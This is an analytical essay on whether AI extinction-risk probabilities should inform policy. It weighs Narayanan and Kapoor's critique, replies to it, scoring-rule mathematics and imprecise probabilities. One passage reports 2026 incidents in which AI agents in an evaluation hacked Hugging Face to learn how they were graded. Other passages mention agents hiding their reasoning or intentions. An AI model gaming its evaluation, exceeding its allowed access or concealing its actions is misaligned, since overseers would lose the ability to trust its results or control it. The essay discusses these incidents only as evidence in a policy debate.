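Treating an estimate as a degree of belief at least gives other people something to check before any catastrophe. Under Bayesian rules, a person's current credence must equal the average of the credences she expects to hold later; otherwise she should already have changed it. Suppose a forecaster at 10% thinks that five more years of research will leave her at either 2% or 30%. She must then assign a probability of 5 in 7 to ending at 2% and 2 in 7 to ending at 30%, and she can say in advance which experimental results would lead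 her to each figure.

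## The case against using AI probabilities in policy at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government needs a reason to share a forecaster's estimate before acting on it, and that nobody can provide one for extinction by AI. A forecaster can make her opinion easier to check by saying in advance which results would move her from 10% to 2%, or to 30%, but that does not by itself give anyone else a reason to share it.

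They object only to using the probabilities to make public policy, because they consider the estimates extremely unreliable and unjustified. They don't mind academics forecasting AI extinction, and they think the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They also largely agree with Scott Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. They accept that better estimates could in theory appear later, but don't expect them to.

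### Three ways to convince a sceptic

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can point to similar past events (induction), derive the figure from a trusted model of how the world works (deduction), or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement.

Induction needs a reference class, and some events have much better ones than others. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. Reference classes are harder to choose in geopolitics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that Greece leaving the euro, which no country had ever done, could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.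 Human extinction by AI is far more unusual than a country leaving the euro. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of them shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

They concede that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. If so, there should be a point at which a class becomes too loose to use in policy, but they don't say where it is.

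In their fictional example of successful deduction, Sherlock Holmes announces before a stakeout that he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching his suspect. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is looking for a jewel in one of six busts of Napoleon, and everything else about the man's behaviour is predictable. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. Researchers have tried to estimate how much computing human-level AI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many calculations as a human brain, and then assuming how many the brain performs. Even if both assumptions are right, the estimate doesn't show whether people could control such a system.

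The remaining option is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard as a real alternative. A subjective estimate still needs a reference class or a theory behind it, but the forecaster doesn't have to explain which one she used. Harford mocks the same practice, asking "why not just make up a number" if the question has too many strands to keep in your head. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, which Narayanan and Kapoor considered the best exercise of its kind, the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly relaxed professional forecaster differed by a factor of at least 100. The participants' written reasons were no better than what anyone might come up with, for example that an AI might persuade people to hand over critical systems, cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or look for resources in space and leave humanity alone.

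Critics also object that a forecaster who allows for the chance that her model is wrong has to guess part of her estimate. The same is true of forecasts about asteroids and particle colliders, so guesswork can't be what distinguishes AI forecasts.

### Why they make an exception for asteroids

Narayanan and Kapoor accept extinction estimates for asteroids because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event and researchers can estimate its risk by combining induction with deduction. Researchers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can relate the energy of an impact to its frequency and extend that relationship to large impacts that nobody has seen. Suppose that impacts of some energy happen once a year and that every tenfold increase in energy makes them ten times rarer. From a few decades of observing these small impacts, researchers could then estimate that impacts a million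 times as energetic happen about once in a million years.

Researchers can also use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few physical assumptions to calculate how much energy an impact would need to raise enough dust to darken the sky for a long time and ruin agriculture worldwide. The frequency of impacts above that energy tells them how often impacts would cause a global catastrophe.

A complete register of small AI accidents would not help in the same way, because no known law relates small accidents to enormous ones. AI outcomes also depend on future inventions and on how governments respond, which are much harder to model than dust.

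The exception covers only part of Ord's asteroid figure. An impact large enough to make farming collapse would not necessarily cause extinction, so Ord had to judge for himself whether anyone would survive. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that the frequency of impacts is well founded, but the table gives Ord's figure, which also depends on that judgment.

The two men classified the risks differently a year later, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They call a risk *speculative* if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the matter. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the real chance was either 0 or 100%, and more measurements settled which. They also count catastrophic *misalignment*, in which an AI system does terrible harm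 by pursuing goals that its makers didn't intend, as speculative. They don't count nuclear war, because its probability mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project argue that this distinction is incoherent, because someone who knew the future would put nuclear war at 0 or 100% as well. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two skilled teams differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but considers this only a difference of degree.

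This seems right. The YR4 case also suggests that calling a number speculative is a poor reason to ignore it. Everybody knew the 2% impact probability would eventually become 0 or 100%, but it was still the right figure to use when deciding whether to keep watching the asteroid.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

A government that bans something has to explain the ban to those who lose by it, whereas someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because people can ignore her. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Political philosophers call this *public justification*. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The restriction would mainly hurt people and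 companies who expect to benefit from open models, and a forecaster's hunch gives them no reason to accept it.

If officials multiply a subjective probability by the number of lives at stake, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance comes to 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that the higher estimate would lead governments to consider drastic measures such as stopping AI development, even though nobody can tell which estimate is closer to the truth. If the loss also includes everyone who might have lived in the future, almost any probability makes AI the top priority, and they compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager.

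Officials also need to know how much a policy would change the risk. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that astronomers can estimate how likely an asteroid impact is if nobody tries to prevent it, but AI has no such baseline. People have to build the system, and companies make their products more controllable anyway to sell them. Gowers's figure of eight million expected lives also depends on how far mathematicians could cut the risk, and there is no record from which to estimate that.

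Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the numbers are useful even for signaling concern. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%. They thought this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. But the example also supports giving numbers, because if Khan had only said she was optimistic, nobody would have discovered that she meant something so different by it.

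The most common reply to the essay is that if the estimates are too unreliable to show that the risk is high, they are also too unreliable to show that it's low. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. They also list several reasons why forecasts might be too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and a high estimate has become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety. They acknowledge that there are also reasons why forecasts might be too low, but don't examine them.

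They defend their focus on possible overestimates in a footnote. They argue that the burden of evidence falls on those who want to restrict freedom, and because these people use high estimates to justify restrictions, the high estimates need scrutiny. If someone demanded restrictions because the risk was low, possible underestimates would need the same scrutiny.

This is a reasonable rule for deciding who must justify a new law, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the risk. Listing biases that raise the estimates doesn't show that the estimates are too high overall, and the claim that restrictions would increase the risk needs its own evidence. The principle is also harder to defend when the danger falls on other people. Someone who might die in an AI catastrophe could reasonably reject the belief that a new system is safe, but companies build it without asking her.

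The AI Futures Project puts the complaint more strongly, arguing that people who are sufficiently uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were certain of safety. Its example is a column by the economist Tyler Cowen from 3 March 2020, which described two camps on the new coronavirus. One extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. The other thought that this required too many unproven assumptions and that very bad outcomes were historically rare. The example shows that waiting for proof can be disastrous. But the first camp had rising case counts, the sort of evidence Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend action, in the form of policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

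Some responses need much less justification because they don't restrict anyone. Gowers agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he was unsure how worried he should be, and thought the stakes were high enough that more people should try to find out.

### Can a track record expose exaggerated risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a forecaster's past accuracy is not enough reason to trust an estimate of extinction risk that she can't explain. Skill in forecasting one subject may not carry over to another. Few people would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. It would also take a very long time to find out whether an extinction forecast was right. Finally, they argue that even an enormous track record would not reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks.

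Their argument depends on how people score forecasts. Under the *logarithmic score*, where higher is better, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If she gives an event 1%, she scores ln(0.99), or −0.01, when it doesn't happen and ln(0.01), or −4.6, when it does. The *Brier score*, where lower is better, is the square of the difference between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

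Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters, F and G, on questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F reports them all exactly, but G never goes below 1%, so she reports 1% even for a one-in-a-million event. They find that it would take about 100 million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

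G's floor is ε, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only when the true probability is below ε, which happens in a fraction ε of the questions. Under the logarithmic score, F's expected advantage is roughly ε on those questions, so it is roughly ε² averaged over all questions. Each forecaster's score also varies from question to question, with an estimated variance of about 0.1, so the random error in an average over N questions is about √(0.1/N). For F's advantage to stand out from this error, N has to be around 1/ε⁴, or 100 million. Under the Brier score, the advantage is only about ε³, and N has to be around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

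These numbers are so large because F and G are assumed to forecast *different* sets of events. Most of the random error comes from one of them happening to get easier questions or luckier outcomes. Anyone comparing two forecasters would give them the same questions. Their scores would then be identical on 99% of the questions, and almost all of this error would disappear.

For a question with true probability *p* below ε, F's lead over G under the logarithmic score is

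ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)) ≈ ε − *p* if the event doesn't happen

ln(*p*/ε), which is negative, if it does

So F usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities and adding up over all values of *p* gives F's average lead per question:

∫₀^ε [*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*)(ε − *p*)] d*p* ≈ −ε²/4 + ε²/2 = ε²/4

Nearly all the variance comes from the rare events that do happen:

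∫₀^ε *p* [ln(*p*/ε)]² d*p* = ε²/4

After N questions, F's total lead therefore averages Nε²/4, with a standard deviation of √N × ε/2. On a bell curve, F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the average is 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

Nε²/4 = 1.645 × √N × ε/2

N = (2 × 1.645/ε)² ≈ 10.8/ε²

With a floor of 1%, that is about 108,000 questions instead of 100 million. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and the rest contribute nothing, so a judge who scored only those would need about 10.8/ε, or 1,080. She could pick them out without knowing any true probabilities, since they are simply the questions on which F and G disagree. The same method gives similar results for the Brier score:

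| Questions scored | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different questions for F and G | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| The same questions for both | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| The same questions, true probability below 1% | about 1,080 | about 810 |

The bell curve is only approximate here because only about five of the 1,080 rare events would happen. By a more exact calculation, F has about a 93% chance of being ahead after that many questions, so reaching 95% would take somewhat more questions, but the number is of the same order of magnitude.

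Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention a forecaster who says 1% where another says one in a million. If 300 independent events each had the 1% chance she gave them, the probability that none would happen would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. If none did happen, those few hundred questions would be enough to cast serious doubt on her forecasts, so a habit of overestimating small risks can be detected.

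The argument about aliens still holds. The thousand questions would have to cover events common enough to score, such as storms, bankruptcies or coups. Doing well on them would show that a forecaster handles small probabilities well in those subjects, and perhaps that she is careful in general, but not that she knows anything about superintelligent AI. Nobody can collect a thousand cases of possible AI extinction to test that. The case against relying on track records is therefore still fairly strong, but it depends on how different AI is from other subjects and hardly at all on the mathematics of scoring.

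Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who says 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. They infer that someone with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end, though in a footnote they say, more accurately, that she should report the average. They think this misrepresents what she believes, but a Bayesian who follows Lewis's rule for uncertain chances should adopt the average as her degree of belief.

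Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts, partly addresses the long wait for outcomes. In trials on subjects such as the effects of Covid policies, it worked as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept those results but doubt that they apply to AI extinction. With so little evidence on that question, forecasters may stay close to the last published median, and their growing agreement would be a poor sign of accuracy.

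### Hickman's defence of forecasts in policy

In her reply to the essay, Molly Hickman, a technical product manager at Metaculus, says that everyone makes claims about the future anyway, usually in vaguer language. Narayanan and Kapoor write that some policies would help even if the risk were "negligible" and that certain policies are compatible with "a range" of estimates, and Hickman asks which range they mean. They also say that restricting AI would increase existential risk, and she asks by how much.

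She gives an example of how stating probabilities can help. A sceptic puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 1 in a million, and a worrier puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000. The worrier, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. The different reactions help to show what they disagreed about.

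The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. If she gave the attack a 1% chance and would put extinction at 1 in 1,000 after it, this possibility alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, to her overall probability, which is ten times the 1 in a million she started with. The highest figure she could consistently move to after the attack is 1 in 10,000. The mistake rather supports Hickman, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said "very unlikely" before the attack and "more worried" after it. Correcting it would make the sceptic consistent, but she would still need some evidence for starting at 1 in a million.

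Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the tournament figures partly because repeating the tournament might produce different ones, but Hickman thinks that changes over time are a large part of what makes forecasts useful. For example, Metaculus asked in December 2021 whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate rose from 34% on 15 December to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers published confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example is impressive, but it comes from geopolitics, where Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasting works, and readers could check the result within three months.

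Hickman compares natural hazards with AI directly. She says people can probably agree on a base rate for asteroids, and that the estimate is unlikely to change much. But she thinks a solid estimate of a very unlikely event is less useful for decisions than a large body of speculative work on a bigger risk. Her argument is plausible for deciding what to study, because research on asteroids is less likely to change anybody's mind, but it is much less helpful to a government that has to decide whether to ban something now.

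The two sides agree on more than their titles and tone suggest. Hickman says the exact spread of extinction estimates matters less to policymakers than identifying the events that might lead to catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor want more forecasts of AI milestones, such as changes in employment or military spending on AI, provided the milestones are well defined. As a warning, they cite a Metaculus question on which more than 1,300 forecasters put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy.

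They disagree about what a good record of predicting milestones would prove. Hickman thinks that people who are repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI deserve less trust when they dismiss the danger as hype. This seems right, since the risk depends partly on the speed of progress. But it also depends on whether people would keep control of a very capable system, and a good record on milestones doesn't help much with that question.

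### What has changed since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their rejection of AI risk probabilities in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They added that the effects of policies are just as uncertain, and that it is sometimes unclear whether a policy would help or harm. They argued that governments should instead choose policies that would remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. Examples include early warning systems, research on AI risks, mandatory accident reporting and whistleblower protection.

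Such policies avoid the argument about probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some choices have no option that suits everyone. Open models spread the means of defence widely and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but they could also make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Limiting who may build powerful AI has the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think compromise will work here. They recommend that governments cautiously promote open models and prepare to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

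Anyone who chooses to promote open models is making a judgment about the odds. Suppose that open models bring a benefit of 1 unit if AI stays under control and a loss of 99 units if it doesn't. Promoting them is then worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor could dispute the 99, and they argue that limiting access might make catastrophe more likely. But they can't recommend open models without assuming that the danger is small enough to be outweighed by the benefits. This is probably the most serious problem for the view that governments can leave AI probabilities out of policy altogether.

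Kapoor and Narayanan changed some of their views after several incidents in 2026. In the most prominent, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in methods of controlling agents, and standards for how AI companies run themselves, which they see as an important way to "pace the frontier".

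These proposals fit the principle of public justification quite well, because a government can defend them by pointing to recorded incidents, without a probability of extinction. But the incidents weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 claim that there was little evidence that could change anyone's beliefs about existential risk from AI. By September 2026 there was at least evidence about how companies behave and how well they control their agents, and it had changed Narayanan and Kapoor's minds on both.

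Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support their view that AI progress is continuous, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. Many people in AI safety see the same incidents as a sign that alignment will become harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Both reactions are consistent with Bayes' theorem. How much an incident should change someone's estimate of the danger depends on how likely they thought the incident was if AI was dangerous and how likely if it wasn't, and people disagree about both.

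Their most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), takes rapid AI progress more seriously. In it they announce STABL, a research organisation, and describe advanced AI as a transformative technology whose capabilities they expect to keep improving quickly. They think people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the technology improves, and that the speed of adaptation will set the pace of its effects. They consider making society more resilient the most neglected defence against AI risks, and alignment only one part of what is needed.

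Kapoor and colleagues also plan to study whether AI could automate AI research, which many forecasts of explosive progress assume. They give AI agents long, open-ended research projects and evaluate the results, instead of asking forecasters for a probability. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The team intends to repeat the test regularly with better models.

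## The case for ranges: imprecise probabilities

In the earlier example of open models, the government needs to know only whether the chance of losing control of AI is above 1%. If its advisers agree that the chance is between 2% and 30%, it can decide without anyone choosing a number, but it can't if they agree only that the chance is between 0.1% and 30%. Supporters of *imprecise probability* think that a range is often the most the evidence justifies, and that someone who says 10% is pretending to know more than she does.

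### Belief as a set of probability functions

A Bayesian's credences form one probability function, which assigns a single number to every claim she considers. An imprecise believer has a set of these functions. *Imprecise Probabilities* (Mahtani) describes the set as a group of avatars who each have exact credences and disagree. Whatever is true of every avatar is true of the imprecise believer. If they all put the chance of snow in London next New Year's Day between 10% and 40%, and all think it more likely than snow at midsummer, then so does she. If they disagree about whether the chance is above 25%, the question of whether her credence is above 25% has no answer.

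The lowest number that any function in the set gives to a claim is its *lower probability*, and the highest is its *upper probability*. Both can be read as betting prices. De Finetti assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a ticket at some price would be willing to sell it at that price, so every ticket has one fair price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, C.A.B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley built a theory of statistics on that doubt in 1991. On Walley's theory, a woman might pay at most 2p for a ticket worth £1 if an AI system causes a disaster of some agreed size, and refuse to sell one for less than 30p. Between those prices she neither buys nor sells. She is still safe from a guaranteed loss, provided that her buying prices are the lower probabilities of some set of probability functions.

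The philosopher Isaac Levi, who had defended the use of sets of probabilities since the 1970s, wrote that refusing to give a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be arbitrary (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*). James Joyce thinks that credences should be no sharper than the evidence requires. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues against this view, but gives an example that makes it appealing. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody has statistics on such people, and it would be odd to insist that the chance that the next item is toothpaste is 54% rather than 18%.

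Ranges can also arise when every individual estimate is exact. If someone accepts all of Ord's estimates but has no idea how the hazards are related, the chance that at least one of them ends in catastrophe is between 10%, the largest estimate, and 19%, the sum of them all. If the hazards were independent, the chance would be 18%.

### Ellsberg's urn

The standard argument for ranges comes from a set of bets that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red, which has known odds, than on blue. Many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow", which also has known odds, than on "red or yellow".

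No single set of credences fits both choices. If *r*, *b* and *y* are someone's credences in the three colours, preferring red to blue means *r* > *b*. Preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" means *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and therefore *b* > *r*.

A range fits both. The person's credence in red is exactly 1/3, and her credence in blue runs from 0 to 2/3. If she judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning, red scores 1/3 and blue scores 0, while "blue or yellow" scores 2/3 and "red or yellow" scores 1/3. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applies the same rule to learning agents. Suppose the share of red balls in an urn of red and black could be anything from 30% to 70%. Such an agent would value a ticket that pays 100 on red at 30, and a ticket that pays 100 on black at 30 as well. Together the two tickets guarantee 100, and a Bayesian's prices for them would add up to that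 amount.

The urn example shows that people prefer known odds, but not that they should. A Bayesian will call the preference a mistake, since nobody learns anything more before the draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's alternative explanation that people are misapplying a sensible habit of distrusting bets with unknown odds. Someone who offers such a bet often knows more than the person taking it. Some experiments have also found that the preference is rarer than most writers assume.

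### Three rules for acting on a range

With a single credence function, a Bayesian chooses whatever has the highest expected value. With a set of functions, different members may recommend different options, and supporters of ranges disagree about what to do then. Three rules are common:

- The *worst-case rule*: work out the lowest expected value of each option on any function in the set, and choose the option whose lowest value is highest.
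- *Maximality*: rule out an option only if some one alternative does better on every function.
- The *permissive rule*: allow any option that is best on at least one function. Levi's own rule starts from this and adds further conditions.

An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose the chance of existential catastrophe this century is between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 3,000 from natural hazards and between 1 in 100,000 and 3 in 10 from AI, and that every combination of the two is in the set. A government can afford one of three programmes. The natural programme would halve the natural risk, and the AI programme would cut the AI risk by a tenth. A mixed programme would split the money and, because of extra administration, achieve only 45% of each effect.

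| Programme | Highest total risk remaining | Beaten by one rival on every function? | Best on some function? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | 30.02% | No | Yes |
| AI | 27.03% | No | Yes |
| Mixed | 28.68% | No | No |

Under the worst-case rule, the government funds the AI programme. Under maximality, it may fund any of the three, since the mixed programme beats the natural-hazard programme if AI is dangerous and beats the AI programme if it isn't. Under the permissive rule, it may fund either specialised programme but not the mixed one, which always comes second or last.

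The worst-case result depends almost entirely on the 3 in 10 at the top of the AI range. An official who wanted more money for AI safety would only have to persuade colleagues that they couldn't rule out a higher figure, and the bottom of the range would make no difference. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports good results for artificial agents that judge plans by their lowest expected value across a set of models. The method is useful where the worst case matters most, but agents designed for the worst case should do better in it, and the result doesn't show that a government should plan its whole budget that way.

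The ranges don't rank the risks either, because they overlap between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 3,000. If new evidence raised the lower bound for AI to 1 in 1,000, AI would be at least three times as dangerous as natural hazards under every function. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% could both accept that ranking without having to defend a point estimate.

Even then, the government couldn't be sure from the ranking of hazards which programme to fund. The natural programme could remove a risk of as much as 1 in 6,000, while the AI programme might remove as little as 1 in 10,000. The lowest estimate of AI risk would have to rise above 1 in 600 before the AI programme removed more risk on every probability function.

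### Overlapping ranges can hide agreement

The example assumed that the two risks could vary separately. But some of the uncertainty about both may come from the same source, such as how well people would recover after civilisation collapsed. Let *R* be the chance that a collapse is permanent, and suppose that nobody can narrow it beyond 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3. Suppose that natural hazards have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a collapse this century and that AI has a chance *C*, somewhere between 1% and 90%. Then

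natural risk = 0.001 × *R*

AI risk = *C* × *R*

The natural risk ranges from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 3,000, and the AI risk from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 10, as in the earlier example. But dividing the AI risk by the natural risk cancels *R*, and the AI risk is between 10 and 900 times the natural risk on every function in the set. The AI programme now removes at least twice as much risk as the natural one whatever the values of *R* and *C*, so all three rules favour it.

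The two ranges alone do not show this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that upper and lower probabilities leave out part of what a person believes, and here the missing part determines the decision. A table of ranges should therefore also show which uncertainties the entries share.

The assumption that both kinds of collapse are equally likely to be permanent also needs an argument. Recovery might be much harder after an AI system had taken control than after a volcanic winter, because the system would be actively preventing it. That difference would strengthen the ranking of AI above natural hazards. The ranking would reverse only if a collapse caused by AI were less than a tenth as likely to be permanent as one caused by nature.

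### Why new data might not narrow the AI range

A range matters less if new evidence quickly narrows it. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this happens for asteroids but not for AI. It calls a probability *canonical* if every reasonable scientific framework would arrive at roughly the same figure from the available evidence. Astronomers who start with different opinions about an asteroid's orbit soon agree, without having to see an impact, because each new sighting fits some orbits much better than others. For AI, the post argues, another year without a catastrophe is expected under both a model in which AI is safe and one in which catastrophe eventually comes, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

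The argument uses Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence under one model divided by its probability under another. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% under a doomed model and 0.1% under a safe model. A pessimist starts at 10 to 1 in favour of the doomed model, and an optimist starts at 10 to 1 against it. The evidence so far fits the doomed model slightly better, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2.

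| | Odds on the doomed model before | Odds after | Chance of catastrophe after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimist | 10 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 46% |
| Optimist | 1 to 10 | 1.2 to 10 | 5% |

For the pessimist, the last figure is (12/13 × 50%) + (1/13 × 0.1%), or about 46%. The two people began at about 45% and 5%, so the evidence has hardly changed their estimates. Their odds on which model is right still differ by a factor of 100, because both multiplied their odds by 1.2. Their probabilities would converge only if the evidence were strong enough to make both of them nearly certain of the same model.

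The post traces the different starting odds to different ways of describing the world. It contrasts the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares it to an approaching asteroid. A certain kind of ideal reasoner gives shorter theories more prior weight, halving the weight for each extra bit. Which theory is shorter depends on the language they are written in, and a change of less than seven bits in their relative length is enough to move the odds from 1:10 to 10:1. The length of a translation between two languages limits how far apart their odds can be, but the post calls this length massive without estimating it.

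### Does current evidence really say so little?

The conclusion follows if the likelihood ratio is close to 1, but critics dispute that it is. In a comment on *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a reader objects that people arguing about AI doom constantly appeal to facts about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and that an ideal reasoner could learn a great deal from them. The author replies that plenty of data doesn't help if both models predict it equally well. That is true, but the reader was questioning whether they do.

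Weak evidence also adds up. If 38 independent observations each favoured the doomed model by a factor of 1.2, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 1,000, and the pessimist and optimist would end at 50.0% and 49.5%. The post argues that observations won't all point one way. When an AI model finds many unknown security flaws, a pessimist may conclude that AI is outrunning human control, while an optimist expects the shock to bring regulation in time. Suppose each observation narrows or widens the gap between their odds by a factor of 1.2. A hundredfold gap would close after about 25 observations if all of them narrowed it, after about 250 on average if 45% widened it, and possibly never if most widened it.

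However, if the two people draw strong and opposite conclusions from one event, the event isn't neutral between their models as they understand them. They can often test their interpretations against what happens next. The optimist in the example predicted regulation, so three years without any would count against her model.

The post also overstates its case in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors in place. A model that puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 50% also puts the chance of surviving it at 50%, compared with 99.9% for the safe model. Surviving the century would therefore roughly halve the odds on the pessimistic model. The claim is much more plausible for the years before AI systems can cause a catastrophe, when both models predict survival. It would hold for a thousand years only if the pessimist kept moving the predicted danger to a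 later date.

The post also points out that any practical test for whether the event has happened will misclassify some futures, because no finite record can prove that humanity has *permanently* lost its potential; it might recover later. This applies equally to a collapse after an asteroid impact, so it doesn't separate AI from natural hazards.

The post's remedy is for rivals to agree in advance on a warning sign and on which way each one's estimate would move if it appeared. Its example is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Suppose both rivals agree that some sign has a 60% chance of appearing within five years on the doomed model and a 2% chance on the safe one. If it appears, the likelihood ratio is 30, and their estimates rise from 46% and 5% to 50% and 39%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.4/0.98, and their estimates fall to 42% and 2%.

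This seems a good proposal, and it goes further than a single forecaster's promise to change her mind, because people who disagree have to commit together. But five quiet years would reassure the pessimist very little. Agreement may also be impossible with the most worried people, because someone who expects a capable system to hide its intentions until it can win doesn't think the warning sign has to come before a catastrophe.

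### Elga's two bets

Elga's main objection to ranges is that they license foolish choices. Suppose that someone's credence in rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. She cares only about money, and she knows that she will be offered two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A: she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Together the bets guarantee her $5. Bet A is worth taking only if the chance of rain is below 60%, and Bet B only if it is above 40%. Her range extends below 40% and above 60%, so the permissive rule lets her refuse Bet A and then Bet B and end up with nothing, whereas a Bayesian would always accept at least one of them.

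One reply is that she should judge the two decisions as a sequence. Elga answers that once she has refused Bet A, Bet B has the same consequences as it would if it were the only bet she was ever offered. If she may refuse Bet B when it is offered alone, she may also refuse it after refusing Bet A. He also considers having her bet as though her credence were 45%, the midpoint of the range. But evidence too thin to justify a credence of exactly 45% is also too thin to justify betting at exactly those odds.

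Elga later withdrew part of the argument. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he accepts that someone who follows the worst-case rule and looks ahead will take both bets. If she takes Bet A, she will also take Bet B, because it turns a possible expected loss of $5 into a certain gain of $5. If she refuses Bet A, she will refuse Bet B as well and get nothing, so she takes Bet A.

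Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and they don't think refusing both bets has to be irrational. Grilo (2026), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, sides with Elga and therefore dismisses an argument that uses ranges to conclude that nobody has an impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to another.

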